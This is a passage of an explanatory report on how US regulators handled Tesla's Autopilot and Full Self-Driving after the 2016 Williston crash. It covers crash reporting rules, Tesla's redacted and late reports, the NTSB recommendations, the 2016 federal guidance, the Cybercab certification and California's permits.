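Tesla also said that it had "barely started" investigating when it told NHTSA about the crash on 16 May. That is a good defence of the quarterly report but a weaker one of the share sale, because Tesla collected the logs on the day it filed the preliminary prospectus and filed the final terms two days later. It could have postponed the sale until it had read the logs, or told buyers that a driver had died and that it was checking whether Autopilot had been on.

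Musk's best evidence that the crash was not material was the share price. Tesla posted its statement after the market closed on 30 June, when the shares stood at about $212. The next day they dropped to $206, then recovered and closed above $216. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, told Fortune that this proved little because Musk's large holding influenced the shares. Coffee thought the death was material because it had changed how the public and insurers saw self-driving cars. Investors in July also had Tesla's safety statistics and knew that NHTSA had opened only a preliminary evaluation, while buyers in May would have had to guess at both.

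Farrell Fritz, a New York law firm, leaned toward thinking the crash was not material, partly because carmakers do not normally disclose fatal crashes to investors. But its share-price evidence is partly misdated, because it counts a rise on 29 June as a response to news that became public the next day. Peter Henning, a law professor at Wayne State University, said the question was close and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects disclosure in close cases.

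The Wall Street Journal reported on 11 July that the SEC was looking into the matter. The SEC declined to comment, and Tesla said the agency had not contacted it. The SEC apparently never brought a case against Tesla or Musk over the crash. That leaves the legal question open, because the agency can drop an inquiry for many reasons and does not have to explain them.

Even if Fortune's side had won, safety would have improved little. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a win would have helped only those drivers who read the prospectus.

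### Logs that only Tesla could read

Prompt notice is of limited use if investigators cannot check what happened. Most American cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of basic information around a crash, such as speed and braking. NHTSA estimated that 92% of light vehicles from the 2010 model year had one that met the federal standard. The standard does not require carmakers to install a recorder, but those that do must follow a set format and make sure that investigators can buy a tool to read the data.

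Brown's car had no such recorder, but it had a memory card with much richer data, including the steering angle, pedal positions, the state of the automated systems and the distance to any vehicle ahead. The car uploaded this data to Tesla from time to time, so anything recorded since the last upload existed only on the card. No commercial tool could read the card.

Tesla retrieved and interpreted the data for the NTSB. It supplied 53 variables and 42 kinds of error message from the 42 hours before the crash. It could not supply the route, so investigators worked it out from the starting point, the speeds and the few roads available.

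The NTSB had to trust Tesla's translation of the data, and it concluded that nobody can independently verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. There is no sign that Tesla altered anything, and the record of how rarely Brown touched the wheel was even used as evidence against the company, because it showed that Tesla's monitoring of drivers was weak.

A standard recorder could have shown that the car was going 74 mph and that nobody braked, but that would not have been enough either, because the federal format, written in 2006, did not require a record of whether a person or a system was steering. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need from automated cars. It asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and to make sure that NHTSA and the NTSB could readily get the data.

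Dependence on Tesla for crash data led to a dispute in *Benavides*, the Florida case over the 2019 Key Largo crash. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accuses the company of trying to hide crash data from the court. The plaintiffs said Tesla had denied having a file the car sent it soon after the crash, until a specialist they hired recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the file deliberately, but the victims' lawyers still needed a specialist to get a record the company already had.

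### The crash in Hebei

Brown may not have been the first person to die while using Autopilot. On 20 January 2016, 23-year-old Gao Yaning died when his Model S ran into the back of a road sweeper on an expressway in Hebei province, China. Few people outside China heard of the crash until September, when Chinese state television broadcast a report with video from inside the car.

Tesla said it could not know whether Autopilot was on because the damage had prevented the car from transmitting its log. It also said Gao's father had not given it the information it needed to investigate. He had sued, and in early 2018 Chinese news outlets reported that Tesla had accepted in the case that Autopilot was on.

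If those reports are right, Tesla should have reported two deaths in 130 million miles instead of one. Tesla had called Brown's death the first "known" one, which could be literally true if the company had not read the log from the other crash. Readers of the statement could not have known that this other log existed.

The crash could have been a useful warning, because a car hitting a service vehicle in its lane fits the pattern of the emergency-vehicle crashes that NHTSA began investigating in 2021. But American law was poorly suited to bringing it to the agency's attention. Early-warning reports cover a foreign death only when someone makes a claim against the manufacturer over a car like those it sells in the United States, and the newer crash-reporting order does not cover foreign roads.

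### The Standing General Order

NHTSA began to require crash reports almost four years after the NTSB recommended them. On 29 June 2021 it served its Standing General Order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers Level 2 systems and automated driving systems, so for the first time crashes in customers' cars using Autopilot were subject to a reporting rule about as strict as California's rule for test cars.

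A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the outcome was serious enough. The current version of this rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed the reporting deadline and, for Level 2 cars, the threshold.

| Rule | What triggers a report on a Level 2 car | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
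| California's testing rules, 2014 | Nothing, because the rules exempt Level 2 | None |
| Federal early-warning reports | A death or injury, if a claim or notice meets the conditions | 60 days after the quarter ends |
| Standing General Order, 2021 | A death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment or tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | One day after notice, with an update on day ten |
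| Standing General Order, 2025 | The same, except that a tow-away alone no longer counts | Five days after notice |

The reporting period starts when the company has notice of the crash, and the order defines notice broadly. A news story, a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a signal from the car can count, whether or not the company has verified the facts. A media article does not count as notice for early-warning reporting, however. Under the current order, Tesla would have had to report within five days of the first call from the Florida authorities, even if it had not yet read the logs.

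Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, describes the longer deadline as a significant easing. Four extra days make little difference to spotting defects, which takes many crashes over many months. They matter more for preserving evidence, which can disappear within a day, as some of the truck's engine data did at Williston.

Dropping tow-aways loses more information. A Level 2 car can leave the road and wreck its suspension without inflating an airbag or sending anyone to hospital, and NHTSA will no longer hear about it through the order. Operators of cars with automated driving systems must still report tow-aways, and must also file monthly reports on many lesser crashes. NHTSA justifies the difference on the grounds that these systems do all the driving. But an unplanned exit from the road is a sign that a driver has stopped supervising,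 which is the main danger at Level 2.

The order appears to still be in force in December 2026. It was issued on 24 April 2025 and, by its own terms, lasts three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA said it would keep the order in its current form for now and was planning a regulation to make it permanent.

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information of this kind, and people need not answer a request that lacks it. NHTSA's last approval dated from March 2023 and ran for three years, so the agency asked in the same notice for it to be reinstated. Companies evidently kept reporting after it expired, because the data include crashes from the summer of 2026.

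NHTSA received 14 comments on its plans, most of them supportive. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety work. One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 cars from the order. The agency refused, saying that reports on these cars had informed many investigations. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies.

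### Late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, a check on whether a company is meeting its legal duties, after noticing that Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

The delay alone does not prove a violation, because the deadline runs from when Tesla had notice of the crash, not from the crash itself. If Tesla first heard of a crash from a lawsuit six months later, a report filed that week was on time. But the order counts reports from the vehicle as notice, and Tesla's cars routinely send data to the company. If a car transmitted a record of its crash that day and Tesla's software failed to flag it, Tesla arguably had notice from then on. For each crash, NHTSA has to establish what data reached Tesla's servers and when.

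A company can owe penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Fifty reports that were each 100 days late would reach the maximum.

Late filing also distorts the public record. The crash count for a recent month can keep growing long after the month ends, so someone who checks too early may think crashes are falling.

### Blacked-out reports

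NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the company's narrative of what happened. Tesla almost always asks NHTSA to withhold all three.

*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had withheld almost none. Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, so most of what the public could learn from the order is missing.

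Lambert, a journalist at the electric-car site Electrek, has been working around the redactions. Tesla's reports still give the city, month, model, road, speed and time of the crash. He converts the time to the local zone and looks in the local news for a fatal crash that matches all these details. Fatal crashes of a given Tesla model in one city at one hour are rare, so a full match is probably right. The method misses crashes that no newspaper covered, and a match shows only that the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, not that it caused the crash.

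Two of his matches show how much the narrative matters. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes both. On the evening of 6 October 2025, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and a semitrailer hit it. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that a driver assistance system was on and that each car's speed was 0 mph.

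There are at least two explanations. The software may have braked for something that was not there, which would point to a fault in the software. Or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the cars may have stopped in the lane after unanswered warnings, as Tesla designed them to. That would point to a flaw in the design, a danger the NTSB's Christopher Hart had pointed out in 2017. The public cannot tell which explanation applies because Tesla withheld the narratives.

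The number of such cases is growing. Tesla reported 236 crashes for July 2026, a monthly record, and four of them were fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). NHTSA had already narrowed the reporting threshold, so broader reporting rules do not explain the rise. Lambert acknowledges that it may only reflect heavier use, because Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than other companies' customers do. NHTSA also cautions on its data page that some totals can exceed the number of crashes, since several companies may report the same one.

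In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further deaths that the investigation had identified. The headline uses "Autopilot or FSD" because Tesla withholds the name of the system, so a reader cannot tell whether the car was running the older lane-keeping software or the newer Full Self-Driving.

When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld information, Tesla told the court in 2025 that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of Tesla's hardware and software performed. That argument is plausible for version numbers, which a rival could combine with crash counts, but much less convincing for a short account of why a car stopped on a freeway, especially when four large competitors publish such accounts.

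NHTSA instructs companies to request confidentiality only for the specific information that the law protects. A company that blacks out nearly every narrative in full is not following that instruction. NHTSA shares the responsibility because it can refuse such requests. Its staff can read the full reports, so the redactions need not hinder a federal investigation, but they prevent researchers, journalists and owners from checking whether the agency is investigating the right things.

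### What to publish, and how soon

Early publicity can mislead, as the truck driver's story about a film and Tesla's account of a bright sky did after the Williston crash, but an official notice limited to the basic facts would have included neither.

The better rule is to publish each fact as soon as someone can establish it. Within days, a company can usually say when and where the crash happened, which model was involved, whether anyone died, and whether the system was on or might have been. It can explain how the crash happened once it has read the logs, and correct that explanation if it turns out to be wrong. Privacy is a weak objection, since investigators can describe a crash fully without naming anyone, as the NTSB did in its Williston report. Version numbers could stay confidential for a year or two, until rivals have little use for them.

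Researchers could test whether publicity leads to false blame by comparing the crash narratives that California and NHTSA have published with the later findings of police, courts or federal investigators. If the findings usually matched the companies' first accounts, the case for waiting would be weak. If they often contradicted those accounts, that would support publishing only the basic facts at first.

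NHTSA could test the claim of commercial harm by ruling on a sample of Tesla's narratives one at a time and explaining each decision. If most contained nothing that a competitor could use, the agency would have good grounds to reject blanket requests. Other companies would also learn from the rulings what the law protects.

The most important question in May 2016 was whether owners would have driven differently if they had known about the crash, and only Tesla can answer it. Its software already sorted roads by type, and its servers received data from the fleet. It could compare how often customers used Autosteer on highways with crossing traffic, and how long they kept their hands off the wheel there, in the weeks before and after the news came out on 30 June. If both figures fell, a short announcement would have reduced the risk to drivers during the 54 days of silence.

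## How regulators responded, and whether guidance was enough

NHTSA took four steps in 2016 that were relevant to the two crashes. It told Google how it would interpret the word "driver", opened a defect investigation of Tesla, published a policy on automated vehicles and issued a bulletin on software defects. Only the investigation forced a company to do anything new. Otherwise the agency relied on advice before a product went on sale and on recalls afterwards, and there are now ten years of results to judge that choice by.

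### A driver with no hands or feet

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how to certify a car that no occupant could drive. Federal standards define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and no one in Google's car would fit that definition. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for this car, apply it to the software, or count the left front seat as the driver's position regardless of who sat there.

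In a letter of 4 February 2016, NHTSA reasoned that if no human can drive the car, the driver is whatever is doing the driving, in this case the software. Many people read the letter as permission to go ahead. IndustryWeek's *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver* quotes Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx, who called the interpretation significant but said makers still had to prove their cars met federal standards.

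Headlines understated that burden, because NHTSA also needed a way to test software against rules written for people. One standard requires certain warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA agreed that the software was the driver, but it had no procedure for checking whether software can see a light, so it could not conclude that the car complied. Another standard requires a headlamp switch that the driver can work with a simple movement of the hand or foot. Google needed an exemption or a new regulation for rules like these, as it did for the brake pedal. NHTSA did confirm that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

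The letter created no new duties. It applied only to the design that Google had described, and NHTSA could withdraw it if the facts changed. The agency also admitted that regulations can take so long to write that they may be "ill-suited as first-line regulatory mechanisms" for technology that changes quickly. For example, NHTSA did not finish adapting its crash-protection standards to cars without driver controls until March 2022.

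### Questions that Tesla had to answer

NHTSA's crash team reached Williston on 21 June 2016, 45 days after Joshua Brown died and 36 days after Tesla reported his death. A week later the agency opened its preliminary evaluation, PE16-007.

NHTSA cannot order a recall at that stage, but it can compel answers. It used subpoenas and a special order, which is a written demand for answers to specific questions, under oath if the agency requires it. NHTSA drew on the survey of other carmakers, the track tests and Tesla's answers about foreseeable misuse when it decided to close the case after 205 days.

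Tesla changed its cars in September, while the investigation was still open, though it did not have to. Such an investigation can apparently put pressure on a company without an order, but Tesla might have released the update anyway.

At the start of its investigation, NHTSA defined the possible problem narrowly, as systems that "may not function as designed". A car that works as its maker intended does not have that problem, even if the design encourages drivers to stop watching the road. The agency later considered misuse as well.

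### Advice for other kinds of car

The policy that NHTSA released on 20 September 2016 contained advice for manufacturers, a model policy for the states and a review of the agency's powers. NHTSA's fact sheet *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety* describes the policy's main feature, a 15-point safety assessment. Manufacturers would tell the agency how they had handled matters such as data recording, cybersecurity and the way the car communicates with people. They did not have to follow the advice or submit an assessment.

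The policy mainly addressed Levels 3 to 5, although the driver who died that year was using a Level 2 system. NHTSA wrote that most of the general advice should also apply to lower levels, but its advice on operational design domains and on detecting and responding to hazards was mainly for the higher levels. Those two subjects were the most relevant to the fatal crash, in which the car had steered itself along a road with crossing traffic and had not detected a truck.

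NHTSA planned a separate assessment for Level 2. According to *DOT Releases Policy for Driverless Vehicle Testing and Deployment on US Roads*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, it would take effect only after a further federal review of the paperwork involved. On 12 September 2017, the Transportation Department replaced the whole policy with *A Vision for Safety*, shorter voluntary guidance that dropped Level 2 and covered only Levels 3 to 5. On the same day, the NTSB adopted its Williston report, which called for stricter oversight of Level 2.

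The 2016 policy also identified powers that NHTSA might later need. Dykema's *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016), another law firm's summary, lists the power to approve vehicles before they go into use and the power to order a company to stop at once. The agency therefore recognised as early as 2016 that recalls might not be enough.

Three days after the policy, NHTSA (2016) issued Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, which set out how it would apply existing defect law to automated technology. Manufacturers that learned of a safety risk were to contact the agency promptly. NHTSA also took the position that a defect exists once the engineering cause of a software hazard is known, even if nothing has failed yet, so it would not have to wait for a death before acting.

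| Step in 2016 | What it required |
|---|---|
| Letter to Google, 4 February | Nothing new. Google still had to certify its car or seek an exemption. |
| Investigation PE16-007, opened 28 June | Tesla had to answer questions but did not have to change its cars. |
| Automated vehicles policy, 20 September | Nothing. NHTSA invited makers to submit safety assessments. |
| Bulletin 2016-02, 23 September | Nothing new. It explained how NHTSA would apply existing law. |

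NHTSA soon showed that it could act before a product went on sale. In October 2016 it sent a special order to comma.ai, a start-up about to sell a $999 device that would add automatic steering to certain cars. It asked how the company had made sure the device was safe. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the device the next day.

A letter of questions had stopped a Level 2 product before anyone was hurt, but only because Hotz chose to cancel it. A company with more lawyers could have answered the questions and started selling. The cancellation did not keep comma.ai out of the business permanently, and by late 2026 NHTSA was investigating the company again.

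### Seven recommendations, nine years later

The NTSB made seven new recommendations after the Williston crash. The table combines their original wording with what the board has since published about them, mainly in its 2026 report on two fatal Ford crashes, its April 2026 status page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, and its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

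| Number | Addressee | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Transportation Department | Define the data that investigators need from automated cars | Closed in 2026 as unacceptable and replaced |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems run only in the conditions they were designed for | Open |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use the department's definition as a benchmark for new cars and make the data readily available | Closed in 2026 as unacceptable and replaced |
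| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Set a standard reporting format and require makers to report crashes and miles driven | Closed in 2026 as unacceptable and replaced |
| H-17-41 | Six carmakers | Limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for | Open, with acceptable progress |
| H-17-42 | Six carmakers | Find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged | Open, acceptable for five makers and unacceptable for one |
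| H-17-43 | Two trade associations | Tell their members about the need for such limits | Closed in September 2024 |

The government did worse than the companies. Three of its four recommendations ended in failure, and the fourth is still open.

In December 2024 NHTSA strengthened its rule on crash recorders, which now have to save 20 seconds of data before a crash instead of five. But NTSB investigators point out that the new rule still does not require a record of what the automation was doing. NHTSA had another rule on its agenda that autumn to fill the gap, but dropped it in 2025. The technology cannot have been the obstacle, because new car models in the European Union have had to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems since July 2022.

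The NTSB sent replacement recommendations to the department and NHTSA on 14 April (NTSB, 2026). It now wants NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to have a recorder that covers the automation, a system that alerts the maker to serious crashes, and a driver monitor that adds up short glances away from the road. Even after nine years of frustration, though, the NTSB does not think every design question needs a binding rule, and it asked the department only for guidelines on matters such as maximum speeds and how to keep drivers involved.

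In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla still had not formally replied to the 2017 recommendations, though the other five carmakers had all explained what they were doing, as IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades* reports. By then Tesla was letting customers try Full Self-Driving on ordinary streets. Homendy objected that it was doing so without first fixing the design problems behind three fatal crashes the NTSB had investigated, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*.

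The board finds one carmaker's response on driver monitoring unacceptable. It does not name the company, which is probably Tesla. Tesla has added a camera-based monitor and tightened its warnings. Its largest change came with recall 23V-838 in December 2023, more than six years after the recommendations and under pressure from an agency that could have required it.

Ford's example makes a better case for voluntary guidance. Ford made no Level 2 cars in 2017 and never received the recommendations, yet its BlueCruise system uses a camera to watch the driver and allows hands-free driving only on highways that Ford has approved. But drivers who keep their hands on the wheel can use the system on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph. Ford applied the road restriction to the feature it was advertising as hands-free, but not to hands-on driving, where customers would probably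 have noticed only the inconvenience.

### What rules written in 2016 might have got wrong

Supporters of guidance argue that the technology changes too fast for regulation and that an early rule can lock in a poor design. The best American example concerns radio. In January 2017 NHTSA proposed to require new cars to carry the vehicle-to-vehicle equipment that the NTSB had long wanted. The proposal was built around one short-range radio technology. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies, took away much of the band set aside for it and chose a newer, cellular technology for the rest. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in 2023. Had it become law quickly, carmakers might have installed millions of radios that were soon obsolete. (It would not have helped Brown in any case, because NTSB noted that it left out heavy trucks.)

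European rules on lane keeping limited hands-off driving to 15 seconds. The limit relied on hand contact as a measure of attention, which the NTSB had just called poor, and it was a bad fit for systems that track the driver's eyes and let the driver take both hands off the wheel. An American rule written in 2016 would quite possibly have had the same flaw.

Even so, a car that followed the European rule would have warned Brown in time, and a mediocre rule can be better than none. Regulators can also avoid the problem by specifying a result instead of a device. For example, they could require a car to detect when a driver has looked away for ten of the last 30 seconds, and let the maker choose the sensor. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, already tests for this.

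Voluntary action had one clear success. In March 2016, carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard by 2022. NHTSA thought at the time that it could not realistically require the feature before 2025. Carmakers largely kept the promise. NHTSA issued its own braking standard in 2024 and gave them until September 2029 to comply.

The standard will be much better than the promise, although it is slower to arrive. It requires a car to stop from 62 mph without hitting a stationary vehicle. The NTSB considered how a system that just met this requirement would have affected the Ford that hit a stationary car in San Antonio. It calculated that braking from 74 mph, over the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, would have cut the speed at impact to about 39 mph. In the crash data that the board cites, the risk of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74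 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. But the standard does not cover a truck crossing the road, so it would not have required Brown's car to brake.

Carmakers were willing to add a feature that buyers could see on an equipment list, but they have been slower to accept limits on a product they already sell, which is mostly what the NTSB requested.

### Fixing cars by remote update

The other main argument for relying on recalls is that a maker can now repair software overnight, so owners no longer all have to visit a dealer. This is a real advantage, as Tesla's very high completion rate for the Autopilot recall shows.

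A carmaker can fix a defect remotely without creating a public record of it. In September 2021, a month after NHTSA began investigating collisions with emergency vehicles, Tesla sent out an update to help its cars recognise emergency lights, but did not file a recall. NHTSA responded that a manufacturer must still file a recall notice on time when an update fixes a safety defect (Fortune, 2021). Owners and outside researchers can learn from the notice what was wrong, and the agency can check the repair against it.

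Repairing software quickly does not prevent a company from releasing faulty software. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because it had programmed Full Self-Driving to roll slowly through some stop signs. A year later it recalled about 363,000 because the software could break other traffic rules at junctions. Tesla repaired both faults remotely, but only after customers had been driving with them on public roads.

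In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation of whether Full Self-Driving obeys traffic law, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. The agency had 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had driven through red lights, and others had entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light reports came from one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla had since corrected the problem.

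The Joppa repair illustrates both sides of the argument. Tesla could fix its software's handling of a dangerous junction without recalling any cars to a workshop, which a written regulation could not have done. But if the software misreads one unusual set of lights, it may misread others, and if Tesla fixes them one at a time, a driver has to come across each one first. NHTSA is better placed than Tesla's customers to ask whether the fault is general.

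### What guidance could not prevent

Transport Topics' *NHTSA Opens Two Defect Investigations Into Tesla Autopilot* quotes Homendy describing American roads as "the Wild West" and Tesla's customers as untrained operators in an experiment. She complained that the United States waits for crashes and then investigates them, while companies are free to ignore advice.

Events between the Williston report and the Autopilot recall largely support her. A safeguard that the NTSB had recommended in 2017 might have changed the outcome of the fatal crashes at Mountain View, Delray Beach and Key Largo. Nobody can say how many deaths a rule would have prevented, since NHTSA would have needed years to write it. But a rule proposed in late 2017 and finished in four years would still have come two years before the recall.

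According to the NTSB, the voluntary safety assessments failed. Only some developers have submitted them, many contain little meaningful technical information, and NHTSA does not evaluate them. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the board asked NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and review them. The board still classes NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

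In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco and refused to apply for California's permit. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no permit. Because each state set its own rules, Uber could move to a state with weaker ones. California's permit might not have saved the pedestrian whom an Uber test car later killed in Arizona, though, because the car had a human backup on board, as California required, and she was not watching the road.

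Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, and since July 2026 the requirement has covered all new cars. This weakens the claim that binding rules for drivers' attention are premature. NHTSA also cannot easily cite a lack of expertise, because it told the NTSB in 2025 that it had enough to develop performance standards for driver monitors without help from SAE International, which had shown little interest.

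Binding rules can also fail if they omit a necessary requirement. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report serious Level 2 crashes they know about, but it does not require cars to send them crash alerts. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. Ford's cars regularly sent the company data, but the data did not show whether an airbag had deployed. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes and nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Part of that gap reflects how well each company can detect crashes, so the reports make companies that detect fewer crashes look safer.

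### A car without pedals

Google's earlier question about what counts as a car's driver came up again on 3 September 2026, when Tesla began using a small number of Cybercabs commercially in Austin, Texas. The Cybercab is a robotaxi with no ordinary steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable federal standard, and did not wait for NHTSA to agree.

NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine the process and data behind that certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car. Google had suggested much the same approach in 2015, but NHTSA did not accept it for the brake pedal at the time.

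Tesla may have a better answer than Google had. The audit notice describes the cars as lacking "permanently attached" controls, so Tesla may be relying on removable ones. There is also a precedent in Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which certified a vehicle without pedals in 2022. NHTSA questioned that decision for more than two years, then granted Zoox an exemption in August 2025 without ruling that the vehicle complied.

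The Cybercab shows how self-certification works when a company is confident that its car complies. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars, and Tesla can add more while NHTSA reviews the paperwork. If the agency decides that the certification was wrong, it can require a recall, but passengers will already have ridden in the cars. NHTSA's own policy had raised the possibility of advance approval ten years earlier, which would have let the agency decide before passengers rode in them. Advance approval would also have delayed a car that may turn out to be safe, and a missing pedal alone is little evidence of how well the software drives.

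NHTSA has now proposed to change the brake-pedal requirement, as it told Google in 2016 it would have to. The old wording stands until a final rule takes effect, so companies cannot yet rely on the change. Removing outdated requirements also leaves the harder half of the job, which is establishing whether the software drives safely, including whether it brakes for a child.

The agency would need performance rules for that, and its list of planned regulations includes some, under RIN 2127-AM99. But being on the list guarantees little, since the rule on recording automation data was listed in autumn 2024 and gone the following year.

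NHTSA can sometimes act before a crash. On 9 October 2026 it began reviewing a petition from a member of the public alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency knew of no crashes or injuries. NHTSA took only 16 days to open the formal review, but has yet to decide whether to grant the petition. A company's internal data could reveal the same behaviour much sooner than a petition.

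### California's permits

California has gone further than the federal government in regulating cars like Google's. Since April 2018, it has let companies test cars with no one at the wheel and offer them to the public, but only with a permit for each stage. This change ended the requirement for a human driver, which Consumer Watchdog had defended after the bus crash.

A permit gives the state a quick way to stop a company. On 2 October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, whereas NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot and emergency vehicles took 28 months to produce a recall. Cruise was a much simpler case, with a few hundred cars instead of two million, but the state also did not have to prove a defect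 before taking the cars off the road.

In California, the police had nobody to ticket when a car with no driver ran a red light. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which also goes to the DMV.

These rules still exclude Level 2 systems. If a Waymo with no driver runs a red light in San Francisco, the company is responsible, but if a Tesla on Full Self-Driving does the same, the human in the driver's seat gets the ticket, even if the software drove the car through the light. The distinction follows from the driver's duty to supervise, but it leaves the state with the least information about the systems that most people use.

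The DMV eventually acted on Tesla's advertising, using its power to license car makers and dealers. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled customers, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence for a month in California, the company's largest American market. Within about two months Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars there. Christopher Hart of the NTSB had criticised the name in 2017, but Tesla kept using it until it faced the suspension.

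### Comparing rules with advice

Carmakers sell many of the same models in Europe and the United States, but since July 2026 only the European versions have had to warn distracted drivers. Researchers could use this difference as a rough experiment, measuring how long drivers of each version looked away from the road before and after the rule took effect. They should compare the changes rather than the totals, because roads and driving habits differ between the continents. If European drivers became more attentive and Americans in similar cars did not, it would be hard to defend leaving these warnings to each carmaker.

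In a simpler test, which would take a few weeks, NHTSA could drive every Level 2 car on sale along a highway with crossing traffic and record which ones prevent automated steering there. This would amount to the verification method that the NTSB requested in 2017, and it would show how many manufacturers have voluntarily blocked automated steering on such roads. A rule would add little if nearly all of them had, but if most still hadn't after nine years, more guidance would be unlikely to persuade them.

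The claim that rules lock in bad designs can also be tested. European regulators keep records of the exemptions that manufacturers request when a new system does not fit an old rule. Researchers could check how many of those systems later proved safe and how long the rules delayed them. Long delays for safe systems would be a strong reason to prefer guidance, or at least rules that specify a result and leave the design to engineers.
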